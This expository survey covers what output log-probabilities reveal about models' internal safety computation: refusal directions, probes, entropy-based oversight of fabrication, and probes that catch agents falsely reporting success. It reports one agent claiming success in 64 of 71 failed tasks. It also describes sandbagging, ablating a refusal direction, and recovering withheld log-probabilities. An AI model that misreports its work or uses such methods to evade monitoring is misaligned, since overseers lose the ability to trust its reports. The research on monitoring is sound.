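# What Output Log-Probabilities Can and Cannot Reveal About a Model's Internal Safety Computation

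## Log-probabilities, hidden states and internal safety computation

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023) gives the example of "computation", which a model may read as "com", "put" and "ation". A token's log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of its probability. Most companies with leading models keep them on their own servers and sell access over the internet, and some send back a few log-probabilities along with the text.

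External safety researchers value log-probabilities because a model's text reveals only part of what they want to know. A model that refuses a dangerous request may have come close to answering it. A model that answers may have represented the danger internally but answered anyway. A model that fails a test of some hazardous skill may still have the skill; researchers call performance below real ability in an evaluation sandbagging. Log-probabilities arise at the very end of the model's computation, which affects how much they can add to the text.

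### From hidden states to a token

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, typically a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe the two basic components: attention layers move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons process information within each position. Each layer adds its own contribution to the vector it received:

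hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the vector at layer l and Fₗ is the function that the layer computes. Researchers call hₗ a hidden state, or an activation.

After the last layer, the model takes the vector h at the last position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product z = Wh contains one raw score per token, the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

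pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A sampling procedure then draws a token according to these probabilities, or takes the most likely one, and appends it to the text. The model repeats the calculation for the next position.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "I", "Sure" and "The", and a model about to answer a dangerous request gave them logits of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 58.32, so the probabilities are about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The log-probabilities are −0.066, −3.066 and −4.066. Each is the token's logit minus ln 58.32, or 4.066. Adding 100 to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a user who has all the log-probabilities knows the logits except for one constant added to all of them.

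Many interfaces also have a temperature setting, which divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities in the example become 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10, while at 0 the model always picks "I". A researcher comparing log-probabilities across interfaces needs to know whether a temperature has already been applied and, if so, which one.

Entropy compresses the whole distribution into one number for how spread out it is:

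H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy in the example is about 0.274 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The minimum is 0, when one token has all the probability, and the maximum for three tokens is ln 3, about 1.099. Entropy doesn't depend on which token has which probability, so swapping the logits of "I" and "Sure" leaves it at 0.274.

The 0.936 is the model's probability that "I" comes next, and "I" could begin either "I can't help with that" or "I'd be glad to". None of these quantities is the probability that an answer is true. Researchers use the term calibration for how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, which they have to test empirically. For example, they can collect the answers to which a model gave 90 per cent confidence and count how many are right. If the model is well calibrated, about nine in ten will be.

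### What counts as internal safety computation

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to represent the request as harmful, determine whether to refuse, and generate the refusal. "Internal safety computation" covers these steps and the corresponding ones when the model complies or withholds an ability. It no longer seems likely that one signal runs through all of them. *Minionese* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in hidden-state space governs refusal: removing it suppresses refusals of harmful requests, and adding it makes a model refuse harmless ones. Later work found many directions that can have these effects, and also distinguished the representation of harm from that of refusal.

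*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the full prompt, which includes a few formatting tokens after the instruction. At the end of the instruction, hidden states clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to comply. At the end of the full prompt, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. The probabilities for the first token of an answer are computed at the end of the full prompt where, on this evidence, hidden states cluster mainly by refusal rather than harmfulness.

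The harm signal used for refusal may be narrow. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Distiller Labs, 2026) reports a causal test on only one model, OLMo, in which progressively larger portions of moral content were swapped between runs. The effect on the model's moral judgments kept growing, but the effect on refusal levelled off after a single dimension, the one for harm.

Models seem to work out the wording of a refusal even later. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer model for English and the major Indian languages. Around layer 11, the direction for harm was nearly the same in English as in the Indian languages (a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical). The change in hidden state that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to this harm direction at every layer, and was largest at the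 end of the network. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that when models write out their reasoning before they answer, the reasoning text can also carry part of the refusal.

### Information present and information used

Researchers usually look for such signals with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. They record the hidden state h for each of a set of requests labeled harmful or harmless, then fit weights u and a constant b so that the score u·h + b is high for the harmful ones. A simpler method subtracts the average harmless hidden state from the average harmful one and uses the difference as the direction u.

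A common measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The harmful request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. Because the AUROC needs no threshold, it is useful for comparing signals, but one cannot tell from a high AUROC alone how many false alarms a working detector would raise.

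The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix directly to a hidden state from the middle of the network. *MMNeuron* (2024) describes this as setting all later updates to zero and keeping only the final normalisation, which rescales the vector. The softmax then gives a provisional next-token distribution for that layer. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) computes an entropy from this distribution with the same formula as at the output. Although the lens's results look like log-probabilities, it requires access to hidden states, so an ordinary user of a commercial model cannot run it.

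Probes and the lens can show that information is present. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can change the hidden state, leave everything else alone and see what happens to the output. In Kompella and Mahajan's experiments, a direction taken from the position where the answer begins cleanly separated refusals from compliant answers, yet adding it to the hidden states produced a refusal in at most one case out of five. The harm direction from earlier in the network worked much better. When they added it at layer 10 for every token the model generated, 65 per cent of the answers that had complied with malicious requests became refusals, against about 13 per cent for a random direction of the same size. Only 4 per cent of benign requests drew a refusal.

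The same experiments include a case where the output log-probabilities would have misled an observer. Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10 during a single forward pass, meaning one run through the layers for one token, and followed the refusal token with the logit lens. At layer 10 its log-probability rose from −6.05 to −4.35. By layer 14 most of the gain had gone, and at the output the figure was −39.70, slightly lower than the −38.39 without any intervention. An observer of the output at that one step would have concluded that the harm direction had nothing to do with refusal. It took repetition over many tokens for the effect to come through. (Their second model did not write out reasoning, so this part of the account rests on Sarvam-30B alone.)

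Interventions can also show what a direction represents. Zhao and colleagues appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Either push could make the model refuse the original request, so counting refusals alone would not have distinguished the two directions.

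### What the output fixes and what it leaves open

The architecture sets fairly exact limits on what someone could infer from the outputs alone. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while the final hidden state h has only a few thousand dimensions, D. All the logits are computed from those D numbers, so a table of logits over many contexts has rank at most D, as *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) notes. Someone who knows the output matrix W and sees all the logits therefore has far more equations than unknowns and can solve for h.

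Log-probabilities do nearly as well, because the unknown constant drops out when one subtracts one from another:

ln pᵢ − ln pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h

where wᵢ is the row of W for token i. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, prove that D + 1 log-probabilities are enough to recover h up to a linear transformation, provided the chosen tokens' rows are sufficiently independent. For GPT-3.5 Turbo they put the number at around 4,600, out of a vocabulary of 100,277. The recovered vectors are informative, too. From a sequence of them, a second model that Nazir and colleagues trained for the purpose reconstructed 51 per cent of hidden prompts to Llama 2 Chat word for word, where the best earlier method managed 23 per cent.

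A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries of h. A user with enough log-probabilities can compute the same sum from their differences, even without knowing W. In principle, then, a user with no access to activations can recover whatever a linear probe can find in the final hidden state at the position of the next token. Rounding can prevent this in practice, and the final normalisation has already discarded the vector's original length.

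The output does not reveal what each of the earlier layers contributed. Apart from that normalisation, the final vector is the sum of all the layers' contributions, and the individual contributions cannot be recovered from the sum. In Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan estimated that one component of the last layer contributed +9.5 to the refusal token's logit while the attention heads of the same layer contributed −8.9. The output reflects little more than the net effect of +0.6. A model in which both components contributed almost nothing could produce the same logit.

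Even networks that give identical outputs on every input can have different hidden states. For example, in a network of two linear layers, W₂W₁, inserting any invertible matrix Q and its inverse between the layers gives (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁), which computes the same function with different hidden states. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes the full range of such solutions and, as an illustration, includes one in which the hidden states of the items in a task form the outline of an elephant. However, networks that must withstand noise in their own weights need hidden states that reflect the task, so real training may allow less variation in hidden states than the algebra does.

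For language models, the last layer is again the exception in the ideal case. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews a theorem that two models with exactly equal output distributions must have final hidden states related by a linear transformation, under a mild condition on how varied those states are. The paper then shows that almost equal distributions guarantee much less. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the gap between two models' log-probabilities, weighting each token by the probability that one of the models gives it. This divergence can be arbitrarily close to zero while the models' final hidden states stay far from any linear relation. When both models put almost all their probability on the same token, the other tokens barely affect the average, even though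 the differences among them help determine h. Developers can also train one model to imitate another's output probabilities, as experiments on sandbagging have shown.

Trained language models differ internally in this way. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs of the small model Pythia-160m that differed only in their random seed. All ten models were 91 to 99 per cent accurate at working out which of two names completes a sentence, but they differed in how many attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, were enough to carry the answer. Two models needed one head, four needed two and three needed three; in the last, the smallest set they found had five. Similar accuracy is a weaker condition than identical log-probabilities. For the stricter case, they built two small networks, one with feedback loops and one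 without, whose outputs match exactly at a given delay. Input-output trials at that delay cannot distinguish the two networks, however many are run, but recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

Refusals that look alike can also have different internal causes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a preliminary note, traced two similar refusals from one of the company's models to different causes. One depended on the model recognising what the user wanted to do. The other apparently did not, and the model also refused a harmless version of that request. He et al. argue more generally that how often a model refuses is no evidence of what its refusals depend on. When they removed one direction from the hidden states of five models that had refused 65 to 91 per cent of harmful requests, refusals fell to at most 1.4 per cent. Between 120 and 200 live queries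 with the intervention were enough to certify that it stops the models from refusing more than 90 per cent of such requests.

### Levels of access

What an outsider can learn therefore depends heavily on which numbers the provider releases, and this varies by provider. The table shows the three-token example at six levels of access.

| Level of access | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Text only | "I", in about 94 of 100 samples |
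| Chosen-token log-probability | −0.066 for "I", the token in the output; on some interfaces also −3.066 for "Sure", on request |
| Top-k log-probabilities, with k = 2 | −0.066 and −3.066, and no figure for "The" |
| Full logits | 4, 1 and 0 |
| Activations | The hidden states, at every layer and position, behind those logits |
| Fine-tuning | A model that the user can train further, and its new outputs |

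With three tokens, a user can find the missing probability of "The" by subtraction, since the probabilities add up to 1, but with 100,000 tokens subtraction gives only the total probability of the missing ones. Users can sometimes recover log-probabilities that their level of access withholds. Some interfaces let users add a bias to the logit of any token, and Nazir and colleagues describe raising the bias on a token until the model picks it, then subtracting that bias from the log-probability of the token it overtook. In the example, "The" overtakes "I" at a bias of 4, so its log-probability must be −0.066 − 4 = −4.066. Each extra digit of precision takes only a few more queries.

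Fine-tuning comes last because it can bring out behaviour that the model did not show before, whereas the other levels let a user observe the model as it is. Fine-tuning does not require access to the levels below it, since a provider can let customers fine-tune a model without showing them its activations.

The usual labels for access are best avoided because papers define them differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies log-probabilities, logits, some activations and ordinary fine-tuning as "grey-box" access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), "grey-box" means an investigator has the logs and prompts of a deployed system but nothing from inside the model. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which presents a method for auditing fine-tuned models for poisoned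 training data, counts full next-token distributions as "black-box".

Methods that sound alike can need different levels of access. The first stage of the audit in *Localize-and-Detect* uses the five most likely tokens at each position. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) tracks the balance between a list of refusal words and a list of compliance words as a model writes its answer. The usual top-k output is not enough for this method, which needs full logits or log-probabilities for the listed words.

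## What token confidence shares with a model's internal knowledge

On multiple-choice questions, researchers can compare token probabilities with accuracy directly, because the answer is a single letter or digit and the probability of that token is the model's probability for that answer. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on questions in this format. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed good calibration after pre-training, when the model had only learned to predict text. Calibration was clearly worse after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

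Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) later measured the size of the distortion in GPT-4o in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave the model 1,000 hard factual questions with four options each and found that its probabilities best matched its accuracy at a temperature of 4.1. At that temperature, a raw probability of 99 per cent for one option, with the rest spread evenly over the other three, becomes 57 per cent. GPT-4o's raw probabilities were therefore far too extreme, but they still ranked its answers usefully. On a fresh set of 1,000 questions, the error rate fell steadily as the rescaled confidence rose. An outsider who has log-probabilities but no labelled questions for fitting a temperature can use the ranking, but shouldn't trust the percentages.

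Where a provider returns no log-probabilities, users can still ask the model how sure it is. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 commercial models on 200 private four-option questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25 per cent can expect a score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. However, stated confidence is a different signal from token probability, and experiments on abstention distinguish between the two.

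### How much of a probe's signal is output confidence

Probes on hidden states can also predict a model's errors. But they may provide no information beyond the log-probabilities, since the hidden states must already encode the confidence that later appears in the output.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tried to remove the overlap. For each token in a set of Wikipedia articles, Carmichael recorded the model's loss (minus the log-probability of the token that came next) and two controls, the highest probability in the distribution and the length of the hidden-state vector. Carmichael then fit a regression to predict the loss from the two controls, and trained the probe to predict whether the real loss was above or below the regression's prediction.

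Suppose a model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.9 at two positions. At the first, the text continues with that token, and the loss is 0.11. At the second, the text continues with a token that had a probability of 0.01, and the loss is 4.61. The highest probability is the same at both positions, so a probe needs other information to score the second one higher.

Carmichael measured success by the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss, after removing from both whatever the controls explain. In GPT-2 the correlation was 0.514 without this adjustment and 0.289 with it. Across 14 models from six families, the adjustment removed 60.3 per cent of the correlation on average, and between 43.8 and 75.8 per cent in individual models. In most of them, then, the larger part of what the probe picked up was already available from one number in the output. (The vector's length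 made no difference in GPT-2.)

One number is a crude summary of the output, and a user with all the log-probabilities can do better. When Carmichael added entropy to the controls, GPT-2's correlation fell from 0.289 to 0.211. The strictest control was a small neural network trained to predict the loss from the final layer's hidden state. This control is the most relevant to outsiders because they can reconstruct that hidden state from enough log-probabilities. At GPT-2's best layer, it reduced the correlation from 0.288 to 0.140. About half of the remaining signal was therefore present in the middle of the model but not at the end, or at least not in a form the small network could find. Making the network eight times wider did not change the result in Qwen 2.5 7B, though other kinds of readout might still recover more.

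Some models had almost no such remainder. Carmichael treats an adjusted correlation of 0.15 or less as indistinguishable from zero. Qwen 2.5 3B reached 0.263, but Llama 3.2 3B reached only 0.091 and Llama 3.1 8B only 0.093. Under the strictest control, the Llama 8B correlation was −0.002. The Pythia models, which share a training recipe but differ in size, show that training can remove the signal after it has formed. The 1.4-billion-parameter model had an adjusted correlation of 0.314 early in training, which fell to 0.106 by the end even as its predictions kept improving. A 1-billion-parameter model with a different layout finished at 0.246.

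The title of Carmichael's paper overstates the role of architecture. The three Pythia runs that lost the signal all had 24 layers and 16 attention heads, and no other size in the suite had either number, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of depth from that of head count. How a model is trained evidently also matters, since Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.313 and 0.093 despite having the same number of layers, heads and dimensions.

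The practical gain from the probe is also smaller than it first appears. Carmichael tested the probe with no training on the tasks in question. The probe and a confidence monitor each flagged the 20 per cent of cases they ranked worst, and Carmichael counted the errors that only the probe flagged. On question-answering tasks, these made up between 10.9 and 13.4 per cent of all errors in seven of nine combinations of model and task. Carmichael reports this as about one in eight of the confident errors that the monitor misses, but the percentages are shares of all errors.

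Any second monitor would also catch some of the missed errors by luck. For GPT-2 on ordinary text, Carmichael calculated that flagging 20 per cent of tokens at random would add 13.0 per cent of all errors, compared with 14.9 per cent for the probe. Since random flagging catches a fifth of the errors that confidence missed, confidence must have missed about 65 per cent of all errors. The probe found 23 per cent of those missed errors, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. There is no such baseline for the question-answering tasks, so most of the one in eight could be luck too. On fluent falsehoods from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the probe performed close to chance, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.57.

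### Confidence as a cause of abstention

Finding confidence in the hidden states does not show that the model uses it. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models use it when deciding whether to abstain. They first measured each model's confidence on four-option questions, then asked the same questions with a fifth option, the token "5", for declining to answer. In GPT-4o, each additional 0.1 of confidence in the first round lowered the probability of abstaining in the second by about 12 percentage points. The question's difficulty, its topic and how easily the answer could be looked up all predicted abstention far less well. Much of the variation in abstention remained unexplained.

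To test for a causal link, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations are open to researchers. From questions the model had answered correctly, they chose 25 on which it strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining and 25 on which that preference was weak. They subtracted the average hidden state of the weak group from that of the strong group to get a direction for confidence, then added or subtracted this direction while the model processed 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2 per cent of questions without intervention, 66.5 per cent at the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0 per cent at the strongest push towards high confidence. Between these two extremes, accuracy on the questions it did answer fell from 59.2 to 53.7 per cent.

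The intervention clearly controls abstention, but less clearly through confidence in the answer. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67.1 per cent of the effect to a shift of probability from "5" to the real options, and 26.2 per cent to a change in how much confidence the model required before answering. But the model always gave its most likely token, so it abstained exactly when "5" was more probable than every real option. A shift of probability away from "5" is therefore almost the same thing as abstaining less. The steering direction has a similar weakness, because it came from questions that differed in how strongly the model preferred answering to abstaining.

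A follow-up experiment avoids part of this problem. In Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, models first answered questions and rated their confidence, with no mention of abstaining. Each model then chose whether to show its answer to a user or withdraw it. From the first stage, Kumaran derived two directions in the hidden states of Gemma 4 31B, one for stated confidence and one for log-probability confidence, and removed the part they shared. Pushing the hidden states along what remained of either direction changed how often the model withdrew its answers. This is better evidence that confidence drives the decision, and it suggests that at least two kinds of confidence do.

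Log-probability confidence and stated confidence predict different things. Across four models that answered without written reasoning, log-probability confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. But stated confidence was good at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer. When models chose from ten verbal grades of confidence, the AUROC for predicting this decision was a median of 0.13 higher than the AUROC for correctness. For log-probabilities, the difference was 0.02.

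Any graded signal might predict a decision based on it better than it predicts the truth, so Kumaran tested whether stated confidence is more than a noisy estimate of correctness. The test removed from stated confidence everything that log-probability confidence could explain linearly, which should have left only noise if stated confidence were just such an estimate. The remainder still predicted the decision to withdraw (median AUROC 0.64), but not correctness (0.49). Log-probabilities with stated confidence removed still predicted correctness (0.69). Asking the model how confident it is is therefore a poor replacement for its log-probabilities when an outsider wants to know whether an answer is right.

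The hidden states contain more information about the model's confidence than its stated confidence or log-probabilities do, but hardly more about whether the answer is correct. In Gemma 3, Kumaran and colleagues could predict both stated and log-probability confidence from the activations just before the answer. Once the activations were included, neither confidence measure appreciably improved predictions of the other. However, the activations predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, against 0.62 for log-probability confidence. Gemma 4 shows the same pattern just after the answer. A probe at that point reached an AUROC of 0.94 in predicting whether the model would later keep or withdraw its answer, well above the roughly 0.82 from all the confidence measures combined. The probe for correctness reached 0.66, about the same as the combined measures.

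Log-probabilities lose this advantage in models that write out their reasoning before answering. The reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model gives it, so the answer token gets nearly all the probability. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than log-probabilities in four of the seven combinations of reasoning model and question set that Kumaran could compare. The uncertainty may be spread over the reasoning text instead, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure it there.

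### Two theorems about text and a test of entropy

All the questions in these experiments had a right answer. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) consider questions that may have no right answer, where an honest model should abstain and a dishonest one invents something plausible. They use two theorems and an experiment to argue that an overseer who sees only the text cannot reliably distinguish the two models, but that entropy and log-probabilities offer a way to do so.

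The first theorem is about a model whose response depends only on the question. Let π(r | q) be the probability that it gives response r to question q. The model is honest with margin ε if it gives a correct answer with probability at least 1 − ε when the question has one, and abstains with at least that probability when it doesn't. Mason and Anand's example is a question about what a Dr Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study. Suppose the study exists in one possible world but not in another. The question is the same in both, so π is too. To be honest in both worlds, the model would have to give the answer and also abstain, each with probability at least 1 − ε. These probabilities would add up to at least 2 − 2ε, which is more than 1 whenever ε is below 0.5, so no such model exists.

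The proof is correct, and log-probabilities do not get around it, because the model lacks information about which world it is in. Mason and Anand's own remedy is to give it access to reliable sources. The theorem also assumes that the model is identical in the two worlds, but a world with the study would often have produced different training data from a world without it. The result therefore applies most strongly to facts that left no trace in training.

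The second theorem concerns whether training can make a model honest when it can consult documents. A supervisor rewards the model's responses but can check only those that take at most a fixed amount of effort, B, to verify. Suppose some plausible answer takes more than B to check in both worlds. The supervisor then sees the same thing in both and gives the same reward, so training changes the model in the same way. The model therefore cannot learn to give the answer in one world and abstain in the other. This assumes that the model learns about honesty only through the supervisor's reward. Adding judges who read the same text doesn't help, because they have no new information.

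Log-probabilities could help here if they differ between grounded and invented answers. Mason and Anand argue that they do, because under standard training a model cannot adjust its entropy separately from its correctness. This is too strong as a general claim, since dividing every logit by the same constant changes the entropy without changing the most likely token. GPT-4o's temperature of 4.1 suggests that post-training can make a model much more confident than its accuracy warrants. A link between how answers rank by entropy and whether they are correct could survive such changes, but only an experiment can establish it. Mason and Anand leave open whether training against an entropy monitor would break the link.

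Their experiment used 200 questions, half with verifiable answers and half designed to invite fabrication by asking about invented people and diseases, future events and non-existent citations. Four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered them. Per-token entropy separated the two kinds of behaviour with an AUROC of 0.757 across the models, while no single feature of the text exceeded 0.70. Mason and Anand then simulated an overseer who can check only some of the answers and replaces any fabrication they find with an abstention. The table shows the share of acceptable answers after checking.

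| How the overseer picks answers to check | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest answers first | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| By entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| By entropy, with a lookup for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

Without checking, the figure was 75.8 per cent. Correcting every error in a random selection of answers would raise it to about 78, 81 and 83 per cent on average. Entropy is clearly useful by that standard, but it beats counting words by only 2.5 to 3.9 points.

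The lookup is there because invented citations had lower entropy than real ones, so an overseer guided by entropy would have checked the real ones first. The difference arose because a model can produce something like "Smith et al., 2024" fluently without recalling any real paper, whereas a real reference involves specific details about which the model is less certain.

Mason and Anand tested five more models through a commercial interface that returned only the five most likely tokens at each position. Entropy computed from these tokens' probabilities still separated answerable from unanswerable questions, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.88. The largest model had 671 billion parameters, so the signal is not confined to small models. The usual top-k output seems to be enough, at least for questions of this kind.

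These results are hard to reconcile with the same paper's remark that a model often fabricates with low entropy and that recalling less common facts raises entropy. If this were true in general, entropy would be lower for fabrications than for accurate answers on all questions, not just on citations. The choice of questions may explain the discrepancy. The entropies of the four open models tended to rise and fall on the same questions (a rank correlation of 0.762), which Mason and Anand take as a sign that the signal depends more on the question than on the model. Entropy may be responding to unfamiliar names and future dates in the prompt, in which case it would miss fabrications in answers to ordinary-looking questions.

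The mix of questions probably also explains why stated confidence did so badly here. The models tended to state higher confidence in fabrications than in correct answers, with AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36. On Kumaran's questions, which were all answerable, stated confidence tended to be higher for correct answers, though the relationship was weak.

### Questions that have no answer

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested separately for two reasons to abstain, that the model would get the answer wrong and that the question has no proper answer. Five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from SelfAware, which mixes ordinary factual questions with unanswerable ones. Wagner compared a log-probability measure of answer confidence with a linear probe for answerability on the hidden states at the end of the prompt. The average standardised scores for Gemma 2 2B were as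 follows.

| Signal | Answerable, model right | Answerable, model wrong | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability probe | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Confidence was high when the model was right and low otherwise, but no lower for unanswerable questions than for those the model got wrong. The probe separated unanswerable questions from the rest but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In all five models, classifiers trained on two output features (the average log-probability of the answer and the entropy at its first token) scored only 0.54 to 0.67 at detecting unanswerable questions, while the same kind of classifier trained on hidden states scored 0.97 to 0.99.

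Models don't necessarily act on this information. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a linear probe at layer 15 distinguishes SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind) of 97.4 per cent. But the model abstains on only 24.4 per cent of the unanswerable ones.

SelfAware's unanswerable questions are often philosophical or speculative, and they read differently from its factual ones. Wagner found that a classifier given only the words of the question, with no language model, reached an AUROC of 0.87. A near-perfect probe on this dataset may therefore be largely detecting a style of question, and it does not establish that the model knows it should abstain and answers anyway. Some of the information can also be obtained by asking the model. When Wagner asked models whether they could answer each question correctly, the reply predicted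 answerability at 0.88 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.81 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only at 0.61 to 0.66 in the Qwen models.

The better test uses CREPE, a collection of real Reddit questions, some of which rest on a false premise. Wagner took 500 questions with false premises and 500 sound ones. Wording is a much weaker clue in this set, and the classifier that used only words fell to 0.59. Output features did no better, at 0.50 to 0.58, while hidden states gave 0.69 to 0.78. Asking the model directly whether the premise was sound gave 0.64 to 0.67 in four models and 0.43, worse than guessing, in the fifth. The internal signal is therefore real but moderate. It is also distinct from the extra signal that Carmichael looked for, since Llama 3.1 8B had almost none of that, yet on CREPE its hidden states reached at least 0.73 and its output features only 0.53.

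Wagner also tested Gemma 2 2B alone on made-up questions about fictional countries, where output confidence did well, at 0.90. Its output confidence was lower for names that it identified as fictional. This fits the suspicion about Mason and Anand's test, in which many of the unanswerable questions contained invented names. Entropy can be a good warning when the prompt contains something strange, but nearly useless when a familiar-looking question rests on a mistake.

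Wagner's comparison shows that the confidence scores people normally compute leave out much of what the model represents about the question. It doesn't establish that the full set of log-probabilities lacks this information, because one classifier received only two numbers summarizing the output while the other received an entire hidden state. A classifier trained on thousands of log-probabilities from the same position might close some of the gap, since those values almost completely determine the final hidden state.

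The missing information is useful in practice. When Wagner instructed a model to check the premise of every question, it challenged sound and false premises alike, with a false-challenge rate of 57 per cent. Giving the instruction only when the hidden-state probe flagged a question tripled the share of challenges that were justified.

### Agents that report success

A similar gap appears when AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, misreport how a task went. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 desktop computer tasks, and it claimed success in 64 of its 71 failures. Confidence computed from token log-probabilities did not predict which attempts failed, but the number of tokens the agent produced did, with an AUROC of 0.802, because failed attempts tend to run long.

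Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Laundering*, compared models' outputs with their hidden states at the moment of decision. The models chose an agent's next step, such as continuing or declaring the task complete, from a description of the screen and the agent's record of its own actions. They built phone-task cases in which the record always indicated success but the screen showed it only half the time. In three open models, the probability of "complete" distinguished real from false success with scores of only 0.51 to 0.61. Linear probes on the hidden states scored 0.74 to 0.79 on apps that were not in the probes' training data.

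Wording explains little of this difference. On the full set of phone cases, including those without a claim of success, a classifier given only the text scored 0.59, while the probes scored 0.77 to 0.80. In two other settings, a text-based household simulation and a shopping site, the probes were perfect, but so was the text classifier, because failures came with giveaway phrases such as "Nothing happens." Surprisingly, the output scored only 0.53 to 0.65 on the shopping site, even though the evidence of failure was plainly visible in the prompt.

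Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues traced the loss by copying hidden states from one run into another and observing how the decision changed. Information from the screen had reached the position where the agent makes its decision by the middle layers, but in the last layers the agent's record had more influence on the result. They then built a veto that blocks the agent from declaring success when a probe on a middle layer indicates failure. In live tests with deliberately introduced failures, the veto raised task success by 18.7 percentage points in the household simulation and by about 5 points in each of the other two settings. It had to be calibrated on states from the agent's own live runs, because vetoes calibrated on the constructed cases did not transfer reliably.

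## Reading refusal from the probabilities of particular tokens

Refusal is the safety behaviour that log-probabilities should capture best, because chat models open most refusals with one of a few stock phrases. A researcher can look up the probabilities of those words before the model has written anything. By contrast, no single token means "this question rests on a false premise" or "the task has failed".

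### The first-token refusal score

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, wanted to measure refusal on many instructions without generating and judging an answer to each one. For each model they listed the tokens most likely to begin its refusals, the set R, and added up the probabilities of those tokens at the first position of the answer. Their refusal score is the log-odds of that sum:

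P_R = Σ pᵢ, over all tokens i in R

score = ln P_R − ln(1 − P_R)

A score of 0 means the answer is as likely to begin with a refusal token as not. In the three-token example, R contains only "I", so P_R is 0.936 and the score is 2.69. Real sets can also contain just one token, which was enough to separate harmful from harmless instructions for Gemma 2B.

Log-odds magnify small differences in probability near 0 and 1. When P_R rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the model's text hardly changes, but the score rises from 4.6 to 6.9. The score can therefore reveal a change in a model's inclination to refuse that is too small to affect its answers. *Steering to Say No* (2026) used the score this way in models that take images as well as text. The paper steers hidden states so that a model refuses questions outside a permitted range. This could also have made the model more reluctant to answer permitted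 questions without causing refusals, but the scores on those questions stayed low.

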